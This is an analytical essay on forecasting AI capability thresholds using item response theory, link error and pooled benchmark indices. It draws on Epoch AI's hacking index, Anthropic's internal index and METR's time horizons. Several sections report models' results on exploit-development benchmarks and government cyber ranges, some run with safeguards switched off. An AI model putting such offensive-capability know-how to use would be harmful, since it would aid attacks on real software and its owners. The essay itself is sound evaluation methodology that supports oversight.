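Some of the data are rough. Epoch AI read several scores off published charts and couldn't confirm the details of a private web-hacking test from the security company XBOW. The April version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, one of AISI's two ranges, in three out of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. Epoch AI had to leave this result out because the index needs the average number of steps, which AISI had not published for that run.

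### Caps for impossible tasks

Epoch AI set the caps of 95% and 65% to allow for functional ceilings. It found that about 5% of CyberGym's tasks describe the flaw too vaguely for a model to know which one to reproduce. Measured against the 95% cap, Mythos Preview's score rises from 83% to 87%. Epoch AI suspects that even 87% is too low and that CyberGym is essentially saturated, because the benchmark's instructions don't make clear that a model must use the specified flaw. When any flaw counts, frontier models crash the program at least 95% of the time.

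The ExploitGym cap is an expert guess. A model has to use each flaw to run code of its own choosing, and ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that 60–70% of the flaws probably allow this. Epoch AI reports that any cap of 50% or more gives much the same results. That is plausible while models score well below the cap, but the choice of cap matters more as they approach it. The table shows how far above or below the suite's difficulty a score puts a model if the slope is 1.

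| Score on ExploitGym | No cap | Cap at 65% | Cap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.2 | −1.7 | −1.4 |
| 20% | −1.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| 42.4% | −0.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

A rise from 10% to 20% counts as 0.8 to 1.0 units, whichever cap the analyst chooses. A rise from 20% to 42.4%, the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, counts as 1.1 units without a cap and 2.1 with a cap of 50%. Adding Astra to the index will therefore require a better estimate of the cap than Epoch AI needed in June.

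### The gap that saturated suites hid

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to Cyber-ECI scores since early 2025 and measured each new model's lead over that trend in months. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The slight overlap between the intervals suggests a real gap between the two models, but its size is uncertain. The interval for Mythos Preview extends further above the estimate than below it, probably partly because of saturation, since near-perfect scores set little more than a lower bound on ability.

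When Mythos Preview came out, some people argued that it was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI gives two reasons for the confusion. Some testers had run only the early version, which really was close to GPT-5.5. And many of the suites people used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version were nearly saturated.

A saturated suite can hide a large gap between models' abilities. Two models with abilities of 3.0 and 4.5 should score 95% and 99% on a suite with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and a few faulty tasks could erase that difference. On a suite with a difficulty of 4 and the same slope, they should score 27% and 62%. Adding the harder suite doesn't change the predicted scores on the easy one, but it provides evidence for placing the models further apart in the fit.

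ExploitBench and ExploitGym did this for the Cyber-ECI. They came out after the first comparisons, and Epoch AI attributes much of Mythos Preview's lead to its big jumps on these two suites, as well as on AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench. A forecaster using the older suites in April would have underestimated Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already given to its partners.

Partial credit helps connect a harder suite to older ones. ExploitBench gives credit for each of 16 stages on the way to full control, so a model that never finishes an exploit can still score above zero. AISI's ranges also award partial credit.

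### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic keeps its own pooled index, the AECI, based on the method of Ho and colleagues. It covers general capability rather than hacking, and Anthropic uses it to look for sudden acceleration in AI progress. When Anthropic introduced it with Mythos Preview, the index included about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Different settings of a model, such as reasoning switched on or off, count as separate models.

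Only a few models and tests connect the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with Epoch AI's. The weak connection affects comparisons among Claude models less than comparisons with other companies' models, because Claude models share many internal benchmarks.

Most of the benchmarks were also easier than Mythos Preview's ability level, so even hundreds of them could do little to pin down its score. "The IRT is only as good as the underlying dataset," Anthropic wrote, referring to the item response model.

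To look for acceleration, Anthropic fitted one straight line to its record-setting models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint, and the slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

The range is wide partly because a sudden jump looks steeper over a shorter period. Suppose progress is steady except for one jump worth six months of progress. Over a two-month period that includes the jump, models make eight months' worth of progress, a ratio of 4. Over a six-month period that includes it, they make twelve months' worth, a ratio of 2. A high slope ratio that depends on one model therefore can't show whether progress has sped up or jumped once.

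Anthropic checked the result by leaving out families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model would have looked like a break in the trend. It considered the ratio fairly stable but named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

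The published error bars probably understate that uncertainty. Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. Any two of these selections share most of their benchmarks, so they vary less than entirely new sets would. For a simple average, the spread would be half as large as with new sets.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research concerns AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upward but gave four reasons for thinking that AI assistance had not caused a doubling of the pace:

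- Its staff attributed the gains they could identify to human research, carried out without much help from earlier models.
- The trend up to Mythos Preview reflects work done before that model existed, so it can't show how much the model itself speeds up research.
- Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic put the overall speed-up at less than two.
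- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution turned out to be smaller or different than they first appeared.

All of these reasons come from outside the index, which measures how fast models improve but not why. The first is the most direct, but Anthropic kept the details confidential and shared more of them only with outside reviewers. The second is a limit of any pooled index, because if AI had started to speed up research inside a company, the index could show this only after the resulting models had been built and tested.

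### Later models and shifting scores

Later models let Anthropic distinguish a single jump from a lasting acceleration. If the pace had increased for good, each new model should have been further above the old trend line than the one before. Anthropic found in June that Claude Mythos 5 was above the line by about the same amount as Mythos Preview, and in September it found the same for Claude Mythos 5.1. It concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the line upward once without changing its slope.

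| Model | AECI in the June system card (95% interval) | AECI in the September system card (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.91 (156.19–162.84) | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.29 (157.32–165.39) | 159.46 (156.30–165.46) |
| Claude Opus 5 | | 160.73 (157.35–167.11) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | | 161.98 (158.20–169.00) |

The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130. From there to Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's best models gained about 14.5 points a year. The interval for Mythos 5.1 is almost 11 points wide, or nine months of progress at that pace. The difference between two models' scores from the same fit may be more precise than their intervals suggest, because both scores depend on many of the same benchmarks and their errors partly cancel. A single jump fits the data well, but the data still don't rule out a modest lasting acceleration.

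The score of Mythos 5 fell by 1.8 points between June and September. The model had not changed, but Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it adds models and benchmarks. Although the shift is well within the error bars, it can distort a trend built from scores published at different times. In the September fit, Mythos 5.1 is 2.5 points above Mythos 5, a rate of 11 points a year over the 12 weeks between their system cards. A forecaster who compared the September score of Mythos 5.1 with the June score of Mythos 5 would find a gain of only 0.7 points, or 3 points a year, and might report a sharp slowdown.

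Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with most of Anthropic's risk assessment but objected to its decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for automated research. He cited METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. The index is backward-looking, so a real acceleration might not appear in it until several models later, which is a serious weakness when the estimate is that close to two.

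### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A pooled index uses one number to describe a model's ability on every suite. But hacking involves at least two skills that may improve at different rates: finding a flaw in a piece of software (vulnerability discovery) and turning it into a working attack (exploit development). OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity involves both, since it concerns exploits for previously unknown flaws.

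Epoch AI found no unsaturated suite that measures the discovery of flaws in source code. ExploitBench, ExploitGym and CyberGym all give the model a description of the flaw. A few suites require some discovery. SCONE-Bench, for example, supplies only the code of each smart contract, but Mythos Preview exploited every contract that Anthropic tested. Anthropic's private OSS-Fuzz test, which is not in the index, comes closest, though it combines finding flaws with exploiting them. On that test, Mythos 5 crashed the target program in 80% of tasks, compared with 77% for Mythos Preview and 62% for Claude Opus 4.8.

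Evidence from outside the suites is hard to interpret. Among 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview became available to selected companies. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free usage to search for vulnerabilities, so earlier models might have found many of the same ones on that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that its maintainers had already examined with other AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly much better at developing exploits, but that its advantage at finding vulnerabilities was uncertain.

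The mix of suites affects the score. Suppose a model is at 4 for exploit development and at 1 for discovery. If 12 suites measure exploit development and 3 measure discovery, all with similar slopes, a pooled fit will put the model at roughly 3.4. With 8 suites for exploit development and 7 for discovery, it would put the model at about 2.6. Splitting AISI's puzzles into four suites similarly gives puzzle-solving more weight.

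Saturation also changes what the index measures over time. For early models, most of the information comes from puzzle suites such as Cybench, because those models score in the middle of the range on them. For Mythos Preview, it comes mostly from exploit development and simulated networks. The chart still shows one continuous line, and a forecaster who extends it to a threshold assumes that the next stretch of progress will also be in exploit development, or that other hacking skills will keep pace with it.

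### How much a single scale explains

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that the distances on such an index come from the assumed curve and not from the data. Under the formula of Ho and colleagues, a model that goes from 50% to 88% to 98% on a suite with a slope of 1 has advanced two units each time. If the analyst replaces the logistic curve with the normal curve, which is also S-shaped, the second step is about a fifth smaller than the first, so the same scores indicate a slowdown instead of steady progress. Lewis notes that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well.

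He adds that people design benchmarks to separate current models. If AI progress slowed down but each new suite covered a narrower range of ability than the last, scores could keep rising at the same pace. The fit can distinguish this slowdown from steady progress only if we assume that every suite's curve has the same shape apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

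Lewis accepts that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and the public index has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. But forecasters need the distances between models, and those depend on the curve. For example, Mythos Preview scored above the range that earlier models had covered, so its seven-month lead was estimated by extending the old trend line. The lead would be longer if the true scale were more stretched out at the top, and shorter if it were more compressed.

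The best defence of a single scale is that it predicts most scores fairly well. When Ho and colleagues compared predicted with actual scores on each benchmark, the predictions explained 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. The errors varied by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

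These percentages somewhat overstate how well the index works, since Ho and colleagues fitted it to the same scores, with only about five scores for each number they estimated. Newer models also do better at almost everything, so any reasonable measure of progress would explain much of the variation. A better test is whether the index predicts results that weren't used to fit it. Its capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, while the typical single benchmark explained 62%. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so this result doesn't show that the index works equally well for other skills.

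A single scale may suit hacking better than it suits everything from geography to advanced mathematics. But the Cyber-ECI has fewer suites, and Epoch AI did not report how much of the variation in scores the index explains. A useful check would be to fit the index without the exploit-development suites and compare its predictions for those suites with the actual scores. If Mythos Preview did much better than predicted while GPT-5.5 matched its prediction, part of the seven-month lead would reflect skill at exploit development rather than hacking ability as a whole.

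## How link error moves a threshold date

When a forecaster converts a new model's ability to the old scale, the result carries link error, the uncertainty that comes from the link itself. *Estimating linking error in PIRLS* (Martin, Mullis and colleagues) traces link error in international school surveys to changes in the pool of items between rounds and shifts in the difficulty of the items that testers keep. Both happen when a harder suite replaces a saturated one.

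### Estimating link error from the anchors

PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds' reading, mathematics and science, links each round to earlier ones through shared questions. For each of these anchors, its analysts calculate how far the difficulty shifted between rounds, compared with the average shift. If every anchor is a separate question worth one point, the formula in the OECD's *PISA 2012 Technical Report* (2014) simplifies to:

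link error = standard deviation of the shifts / √(number of anchors)

This is the standard error of the shift B when the analyst fixes the slope A at 1. A different choice of anchors would have given a slightly different B, and the more the anchors disagree, the more that choice matters. With a standard deviation of 0.4 units, five anchors give a link error of 0.18 units and twenty give 0.09. If the best models gain 1.2 units a year, those errors are worth 1.8 months and 0.9 months. (PISA has since changed its method, and Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2024), in *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA*, study the newer one.)

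The full formula counts groups of related questions rather than single questions, because questions about the same text tend to shift together. Hacking tasks from the same competition may also shift together. Suppose twenty anchors come from four competitions, and the tasks from each competition all shift by the same amount. The link then has four independent pieces of evidence rather than twenty, so its error is 0.2 units instead of 0.09.

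The formula measures only disagreement among the anchors, so it would give a link error of zero even if all of them had become easier for newer models by the same amount.

A standard deviation of 0.4 is also optimistic for an AI suite, because the estimated difficulties contain random error. With 20 models in each calibration and a standard error of 0.5 per difficulty, an anchor that hasn't changed will appear to shift by about 0.7 units. The table adds this random error to true shifts with a standard deviation of 0.4 and gives the link error in months.

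| Anchors | Difficulties known exactly | 80 models per calibration | 20 models per calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

### Calibrating on few or clustered models

The last two columns assume that the analyst knows the models' abilities and that those abilities are close to the anchors' difficulties. Real calibrations are less favourable. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually have far fewer test-takers and far more items than school tests. The models' abilities may also be skewed or clustered rather than following the bell curve that standard methods were designed for.

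One simulation study compared four ways of estimating item parameters: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network. It took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks and simulated results under three common item response models. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled better could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few language models or their abilities weren't normally distributed.

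A 40-task hacking suite is small enough for the classical methods, so its testers can avoid the first problem. But they will still have few models, and those models tend to come in clusters, such as a group of older open-weight models and a group of recent frontier ones. Suppose ten models have an ability of 0, another ten have an ability of 4, and an anchor has a difficulty of 2. Nearly all the weak models fail the anchor and nearly all the strong ones solve it, so the results give little information about where its difficulty lies between 0 and 4. With a discrimination of 1, its difficulty has a standard error of 0.69 instead of 0.5. If all five anchors had this standard error in both calibrations, the link error would rise from 3.6 months to 4.7.

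### An error that every converted score shares

Testing more models on the successor doesn't average link error away, because the same A and B convert every score. If B is 0.2 units too high, all the converted abilities are 0.2 units too high, and so is their average.

PISA has the same problem with whole countries. Norway's average mathematics score was 495 in 2003 and 498 in 2009. Each average had a standard error of about 2.4 points because Norway tested only a sample of pupils, and the link between the two rounds added an error of 1.99. The standard error of the three-point gain was therefore:

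√(2.38² + 2.40² + 1.99²) = 3.92

Norway could have tested every pupil in the country in both years, and the gain would still have had a standard error of 1.99.

More models do help if they attempt the anchors, because they improve the estimates of the anchors' new difficulties. This moves the link error towards the first column of the table above. They can't reduce it further, because the remaining error comes from real changes in the anchors.

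The OECD notes that link error doesn't affect the gap between two countries in the same round, because both scores are wrong by the same amount. Likewise, an error in B doesn't change the gap between two models tested on the successor, but it does change how far each model is from a threshold on the old scale.

### Why the slope matters more above the anchors

As the five-anchor example showed, an error in the slope A makes no difference at the anchors' average difficulty but matters more the further a model is above it. If the slope error and the link error are independent:

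variance of converted ability due to the link = link error² + (distance × standard error of A)²

In that example, the anchors are half a unit apart on the successor's scale. If their shifts have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of A is about 0.25. The next table shows the link error in months at different distances above the anchors' average. The third column assumes four anchors at each of the five difficulties.

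| Distance above the average anchor | 5 anchors | 20 anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 (the hardest anchor) | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 (the model in the example) | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 2.5 | 6.6 | 3.3 |

For the example model, the link is more than twice as uncertain as the simple formula gives. Spreading the anchors out helps almost as much as adding more. Spacing five anchors one unit apart, instead of half a unit, would cut the model's link error from 4.2 months to 2.6. Hard anchors help most, because they also bring the anchors' average difficulty closer to the level of the leading models.

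### From ability to a date

If progress continues at a steady pace, the crossing date is:

t = now + (threshold − ability) / trend

An error of 0.1 units in ability moves the date by 0.1 divided by the trend. An error in the trend matters more the further away the threshold is. If all the errors are small and independent, their variances add up to:

variance of t ≈ [variance of ability + link variance + (t − now)² × variance of trend] / trend²

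The link variance here is the one from the previous formula, including the slope. An uncertain threshold would add its own variance inside the brackets.

In the example, ability is 3.8, the threshold is 4.4 and the trend is 1.2 units a year, so the crossing is six months away. Suppose the model solved about 73% of 40 equally difficult successor tasks. Its ability then has a standard error of 0.36 on the successor's scale, or 0.43 after conversion. The link contributes 0.42. If the trend has a standard error of 0.3 units a year, it contributes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The total is:

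√(0.43² + 0.42² + 0.15²) / 1.2 = 0.51 years

The forecast is six months, with a standard error of about six months. The 95% interval runs from six months ago to 18 months from now, and the model has roughly a one-in-six chance of having already crossed the threshold. Even if testers knew the model's ability on the successor exactly, the standard error would still be 4.5 months.

Link error has the most influence when the threshold is close, which is when a developer has to decide whether to build safeguards now. If the crossing were three years away, uncertainty in the trend would contribute 0.9 units, far more than link error or any other source.

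Even with link error, the successor gives a more precise ability estimate than the nearly saturated old suite. If the old suite's 40 tasks all had a difficulty of zero, a model at 3.8 would solve 98% of them, and its ability estimate would have a standard error of 1.08 units. Using the successor and a five-anchor link reduces that to 0.60. One real time-horizon estimate shows how large the error gets on a nearly saturated suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every six months, the ends of that interval are 22 months apart.

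The formula assumes that the errors in ability and trend are independent, which is wrong if the trend is calculated from scores on both suites. Suppose a model scored 2.6 on the old suite a year ago, and today's model correctly converts to 3.8. If the link overstates ability by 0.4 units, today's model appears at 4.2, the trend rises to 1.6 units a year, and the threshold seems six weeks away instead of six months. If the link understates ability by 0.4 units, the model appears at 3.4, the trend falls to 0.8 units a year, and the threshold seems 15 months away. With the same link errors, a forecaster who took the trend from the old suite alone would have estimated two months and ten months, respectively.

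Simulation handles such cases better than the formula. To find the error in a country's annual rate of change, PISA's analysts draw 500 random link errors, add them to the earlier scores and recalculate the rate each time. The spread of the 500 rates is the error. A forecaster can find the error in a crossing date the same way, by drawing a new link error and refitting the trend each time.

Jewsbury and colleagues compute a new link for every plausible set of item parameters, which accounts for errors that affect both the link and the ability estimates. If a calibration makes all the anchors look too hard on the new scale, it also makes the models that solve them look too able, but the linking constant B is then lower, which cancels much of the error. Adding the two errors as if they were independent would overstate the uncertainty in this case and could understate it in others.

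### Converting a threshold or setting a new one

A tester can convert the threshold to the new suite's scale instead of converting the models' scores to the old one. A threshold at 4.4 on the old scale becomes (4.4 − 2.6) / 1.2 = 1.5 on the new one. If the new suite has 40 tasks, each with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, a model at the threshold would solve about 33 of them. Error in the five-anchor link makes that number uncertain by about three tasks.

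The alternative is to ask experts to set a new threshold. Exam boards use the Angoff method to set pass marks. Each expert imagines a candidate who is barely good enough to pass and estimates the chance that this candidate answers each question correctly. The sum of the chances is the pass mark. For a hacking suite, the candidate would be a model that just meets the threshold's verbal description.

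Bramley and Benton (2017), in *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgment for linking cut-scores on two tests*, simulated both approaches using exam results from 15,731 candidates. They built two 60-mark tests and tried to find the marks on the second that matched 15 and 45 on the first. The statistical link used 90 candidates on each test. The simulated expert estimates had a correlation with the questions' true difficulty of either 0.6, which is typical of published studies, or 0.9, which is very optimistic. The table gives the root mean square error in marks.

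| Method | Low pass mark | High pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Link, random candidates, good anchor test | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Link, candidates from only three schools per test | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Link, random candidates, weaker anchor test | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Expert judgement, correlation 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Expert judgement, correlation 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

With a good sample and a good anchor test, the link was more accurate than typical experts. It lost that advantage when the candidates came from a few schools, and at the low pass mark it did much worse with a weaker anchor test. The simulation probably overstates the experts' accuracy, because it assumed they judged the average difficulty and the spread correctly. Bramley and Benton cite evidence that real judges overrate the difficulty of easy questions and underrate that of hard ones.

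Dwyer (2016), in *Maintaining Equivalent Cut Scores for Small Sample Test Forms*, found a clearer advantage for linking. With samples of 10 to 100 candidates from a national certification test, linking consistently gave pass marks with less bias and less random error than a new round of judgement. His judges were less accurate than usual, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.49, which may explain some of the difference.

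Evaluators of AI models are closer to the unfavourable cases, because models from a few developers resemble pupils from a few schools and five hacking tasks make a weak anchor test. Both studies also linked tests of similar difficulty, whereas the new suite is harder than the old one. But experts would struggle too, since nobody has seen a model that only just meets a new threshold.

Conversion also helps forecasting because it keeps the threshold where it was. If experts set the threshold at 1.2 on the successor instead of 1.5, the forecast crossing moves from six months away to less than three, although no model has improved. A tester could reasonably convert the threshold, ask experts to set one independently as a check, and publish both dates if the two thresholds differ.

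Conversion stops making sense when the successor tests something different. PISA started a new mathematics scale in 2003 because its 2000 test had covered only two of the four areas in the 2003 test. Experts then have to set the threshold again, and the forecaster has to start a new trend.

### Costa's two links

Costa estimated two links from published results, using evidence available up to August 12, 2026. The first connects versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time-horizon suite using seven models. Costa took logarithms to base 2, so one unit is one doubling of the time horizon. A slope of 1 would mean that the newer version multiplies every model's time horizon by the same factor. The estimated slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out each model in turn gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, so the result doesn't depend on any one model.

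The second link uses six models to join the MMLU exam to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Its slope depends on how the analyst transforms the percentages.

| Scale for the scores | Slope |
|---|---|
| Logit, the scale of the item response model | 0.976 |
| Probit, based on the normal curve | 1.043 |
| Raw percentages | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 |

Suppose, for example, that the successor is 1.5 logits harder for every model. A model that scored 73% on the old suite scores 38% on the new one, and a model that scored 92% scores 73%. On the logit scale the slope is 1, because both models dropped by the same amount. In percentages, the gap between them grows from 19 points to 35, which is a slope of 1.8. The gap grows because strong models' scores are compressed near the old suite's ceiling and more spread out on the successor.

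The logit and probit scales suit scores that can't go below zero or above 100%, but Costa doesn't treat either as uniquely correct. A logit slope near 1 also isn't strong evidence that the link is a pure shift. The slope's confidence interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so the true slope could easily be 15% away from 1.

Neither link has enough models to detect a moderate departure from a slope of 1. Each has an 80% chance of detecting a departure only if it reaches about 25%. At the departures Costa observed, the chance was 63% for METR's suites and 6% for the two exams. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 common models for METR's suites and 23 for the exams, if the noise and the spread of abilities stayed the same. Choosing models further apart in ability would reduce those numbers a lot, because in a simple regression doubling the spread helps as much as quadrupling the number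 of models.

Costa acknowledges several limits to this evidence. Both links are small, and nobody designed them in advance. MMLU-Pro changed the questions, the number of answer options and the amount of reasoning required, so that link is a stress test rather than a proper equating study. The audit covers only public results for 62 selected AI systems, and developers may hold much better data. METR's programme supplied 52 of the audit's 71 main quantitative results, so errors in METR's methods could affect most of them.

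The regression also treats the old scores as exact. Random error in those scores would normally flatten the line, and so would errors common to both versions, which share many tasks. The true slope between METR's versions may therefore be somewhat steeper than 1.206.

### A link slope that looks like acceleration

A slope above 1 makes steady progress look faster after a switch to the new scale. If time horizons double every six months on the old scale, a slope of 1.206 turns each doubling into 1.206 doublings on the new one, so the doubling time becomes 6 / 1.206 = 5.0 months. Across Costa's confidence interval for the slope, the doubling time for the same models ranges from 4.3 to 5.9 months.

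The switch between suites can itself look like an even larger change. The table shows four models released six months apart, assuming that the two suites agree on the first model.

| Release | Old suite | New suite | Chart that switches after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.0 hours | 1.0 hours | 1.0 hours |
| Month 6 | 2.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Month 12 | 4.0 hours | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
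| Month 18 | 8.0 hours | 12.3 hours | 12.3 hours |

On the last chart, the doubling time falls from 6 months to 4.2 and then settles at 5.0. A forecaster could mistake this for a burst of progress followed by a permanently faster pace.

Rerunning the first two models on the new suite reveals the mistake. Their abilities haven't changed, so any widening of the gap between them comes from the change of suite. With those results added, the new-suite column shows a steady doubling time of 5.0 months and no bend. If progress had accelerated, the bend would remain when every model had taken the same suite. Keeping a standing panel of models to rerun makes this check routine.

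The threshold has to be converted to the new scale too. A threshold of 16 hours on the old suite corresponds to about 28 hours on the new one, and the best models reach it in month 24 on either suite. A forecaster who kept the threshold at 16 hours after the switch would predict month 20.

A single slope may also be too simple. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a constant rate would move quickly through the first range and then appear to slow down. If two suites have different mixes of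 tasks, a slope estimated from models in one range may not hold in the next.

Trends are often more reliable than levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results after allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would change every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of six months, that would move the crossing of an outside threshold, such as a month of expert work, by about seven months. The trend could also be biased if METR timed stronger experts on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

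Even with a sound link, a change in the pace of progress is harder to establish than progress itself. In an example from PISA, Greece's average mathematics score rose by 14 points between 2003 and 2006 and by 7 points between 2006 and 2009. The apparent slowdown of 7 points has a standard error of 8.3. If the 2006 score is too high, it exaggerates the first gain and shrinks the second. An error in the score of the model that marks the switch between two suites would likewise distort a forecaster's estimates of progress both before and after the switch.

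A slope of about 1.2 is too small to explain the largest reported accelerations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's internal index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, though METR was uncertain about the cause. Anthropic's own slope ratios for Mythos Preview started at 1.86. The index pools hundreds of benchmarks, so Costa's slope is only a rough guide here. If a link that steep had inflated METR's figure, progress would still have sped up about 1.6-fold, or 1.4-fold at the top of Costa's interval.

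## The blind interval between two calibrated suites

Every link described so far needs models with usable scores on both suites, and for long stretches there may be none. The old suite is saturated, nobody has calibrated and linked the successor, and developers keep releasing stronger models. During this blind interval, forecasters know that ability is rising but can't measure how fast.

### When the interval opens and closes

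The blind interval begins when the standard error of the newest model's ability on the old suite exceeds the gain forecasters expect from one release to the next. After that, they can't tell an ordinary release from one with no progress or one with twice the usual progress.

If the best models gain 1.2 units a year and a new one arrives every four months, the expected gain per model is 0.4 units. On 40 equally difficult tasks with a = 1, the standard error reaches 0.4, and the blind interval begins, when a model solves 81% of them. The table gives the score at which the interval begins for other gains and for repeated attempts.

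| Expected gain per release | One attempt at each of 40 tasks | Ten independent attempts at each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 units | 81% | 98.4% |
| 0.6 units | 92% | 99.3% |
| 1.0 unit | 97% | 99.7% |

Few people would call a suite saturated at 81%. Repeated attempts help, but less than the last column suggests, because real attempts at the same task are not independent.

The blind interval ends when at least three models score between about 10% and 90% on the successor and a link to the old scale exists. Two models are enough to fit a straight-line link, but at least one more is needed to check it.

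Publishing a successor therefore doesn't end the interval. If its tasks' difficulty is three units above the best model's ability, that model solves about two of 40. If ability then rises by 1.2 units a year and a new model is released every four months, the first model to reach 10% arrives after eight months and the third after 16. Until then, the successor's scores are as uninformative as the old suite's, for the same mathematical reason.

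Models can also skip the middle range entirely. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the institute's hardest cyber range, which has stronger security controls than the earlier range The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. With model safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run.

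If the true success rates were below 10% and above 90%, the gain was at least 4.4 units when the discrimination a = 1, but a gain of 1.1 units would explain the same results when a = 4. Zero Energy, scored as solved or not solved, is a single item, and nobody can estimate its discrimination when no model scores in between. It went from too hard to too easy without providing a measurement of the distance between two models.

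### METR's nine months

METR's time horizons show how long a blind interval can last. Claude Opus 4.5 completed tasks of about five hours half the time. Opus 4.6 followed 2.5 months later, and METR added it on February 20, 2026, with a time horizon of about 12 hours and the confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours given earlier. That confidence interval is 3.6 doublings wide, so the standard error is about 0.9 doublings. If time horizons double every four months, the expected gain over 2.5 months is 0.6 doublings, which is less than the standard error, so the blind interval had begun by the definition above.

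Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in March that it was "really hard to discriminate between different capability levels" in this range. In January she had forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026 and gave a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Less than two months later, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

Claude Mythos Preview made the problem plainer. METR put an early version at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, but only five of the suite's 228 tasks are at least 16 hours long. When METR added the model on May 8, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Despite the "or more", a forecaster who wants a cautious lower bound should use 8.5 hours, where the interval starts, instead of 16. The upper end is even less reliable, because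 METR calculates its intervals by resampling the tasks it has, which can't show how the model would have done on longer ones.

METR published its next measurement on November 20, nine months after it added Opus 4.6. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks in the update and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

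It also added tasks that call for judgement, for which the blind interval may remain. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, so a pass-or-fail score would have shown no progress. On a graded scale, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

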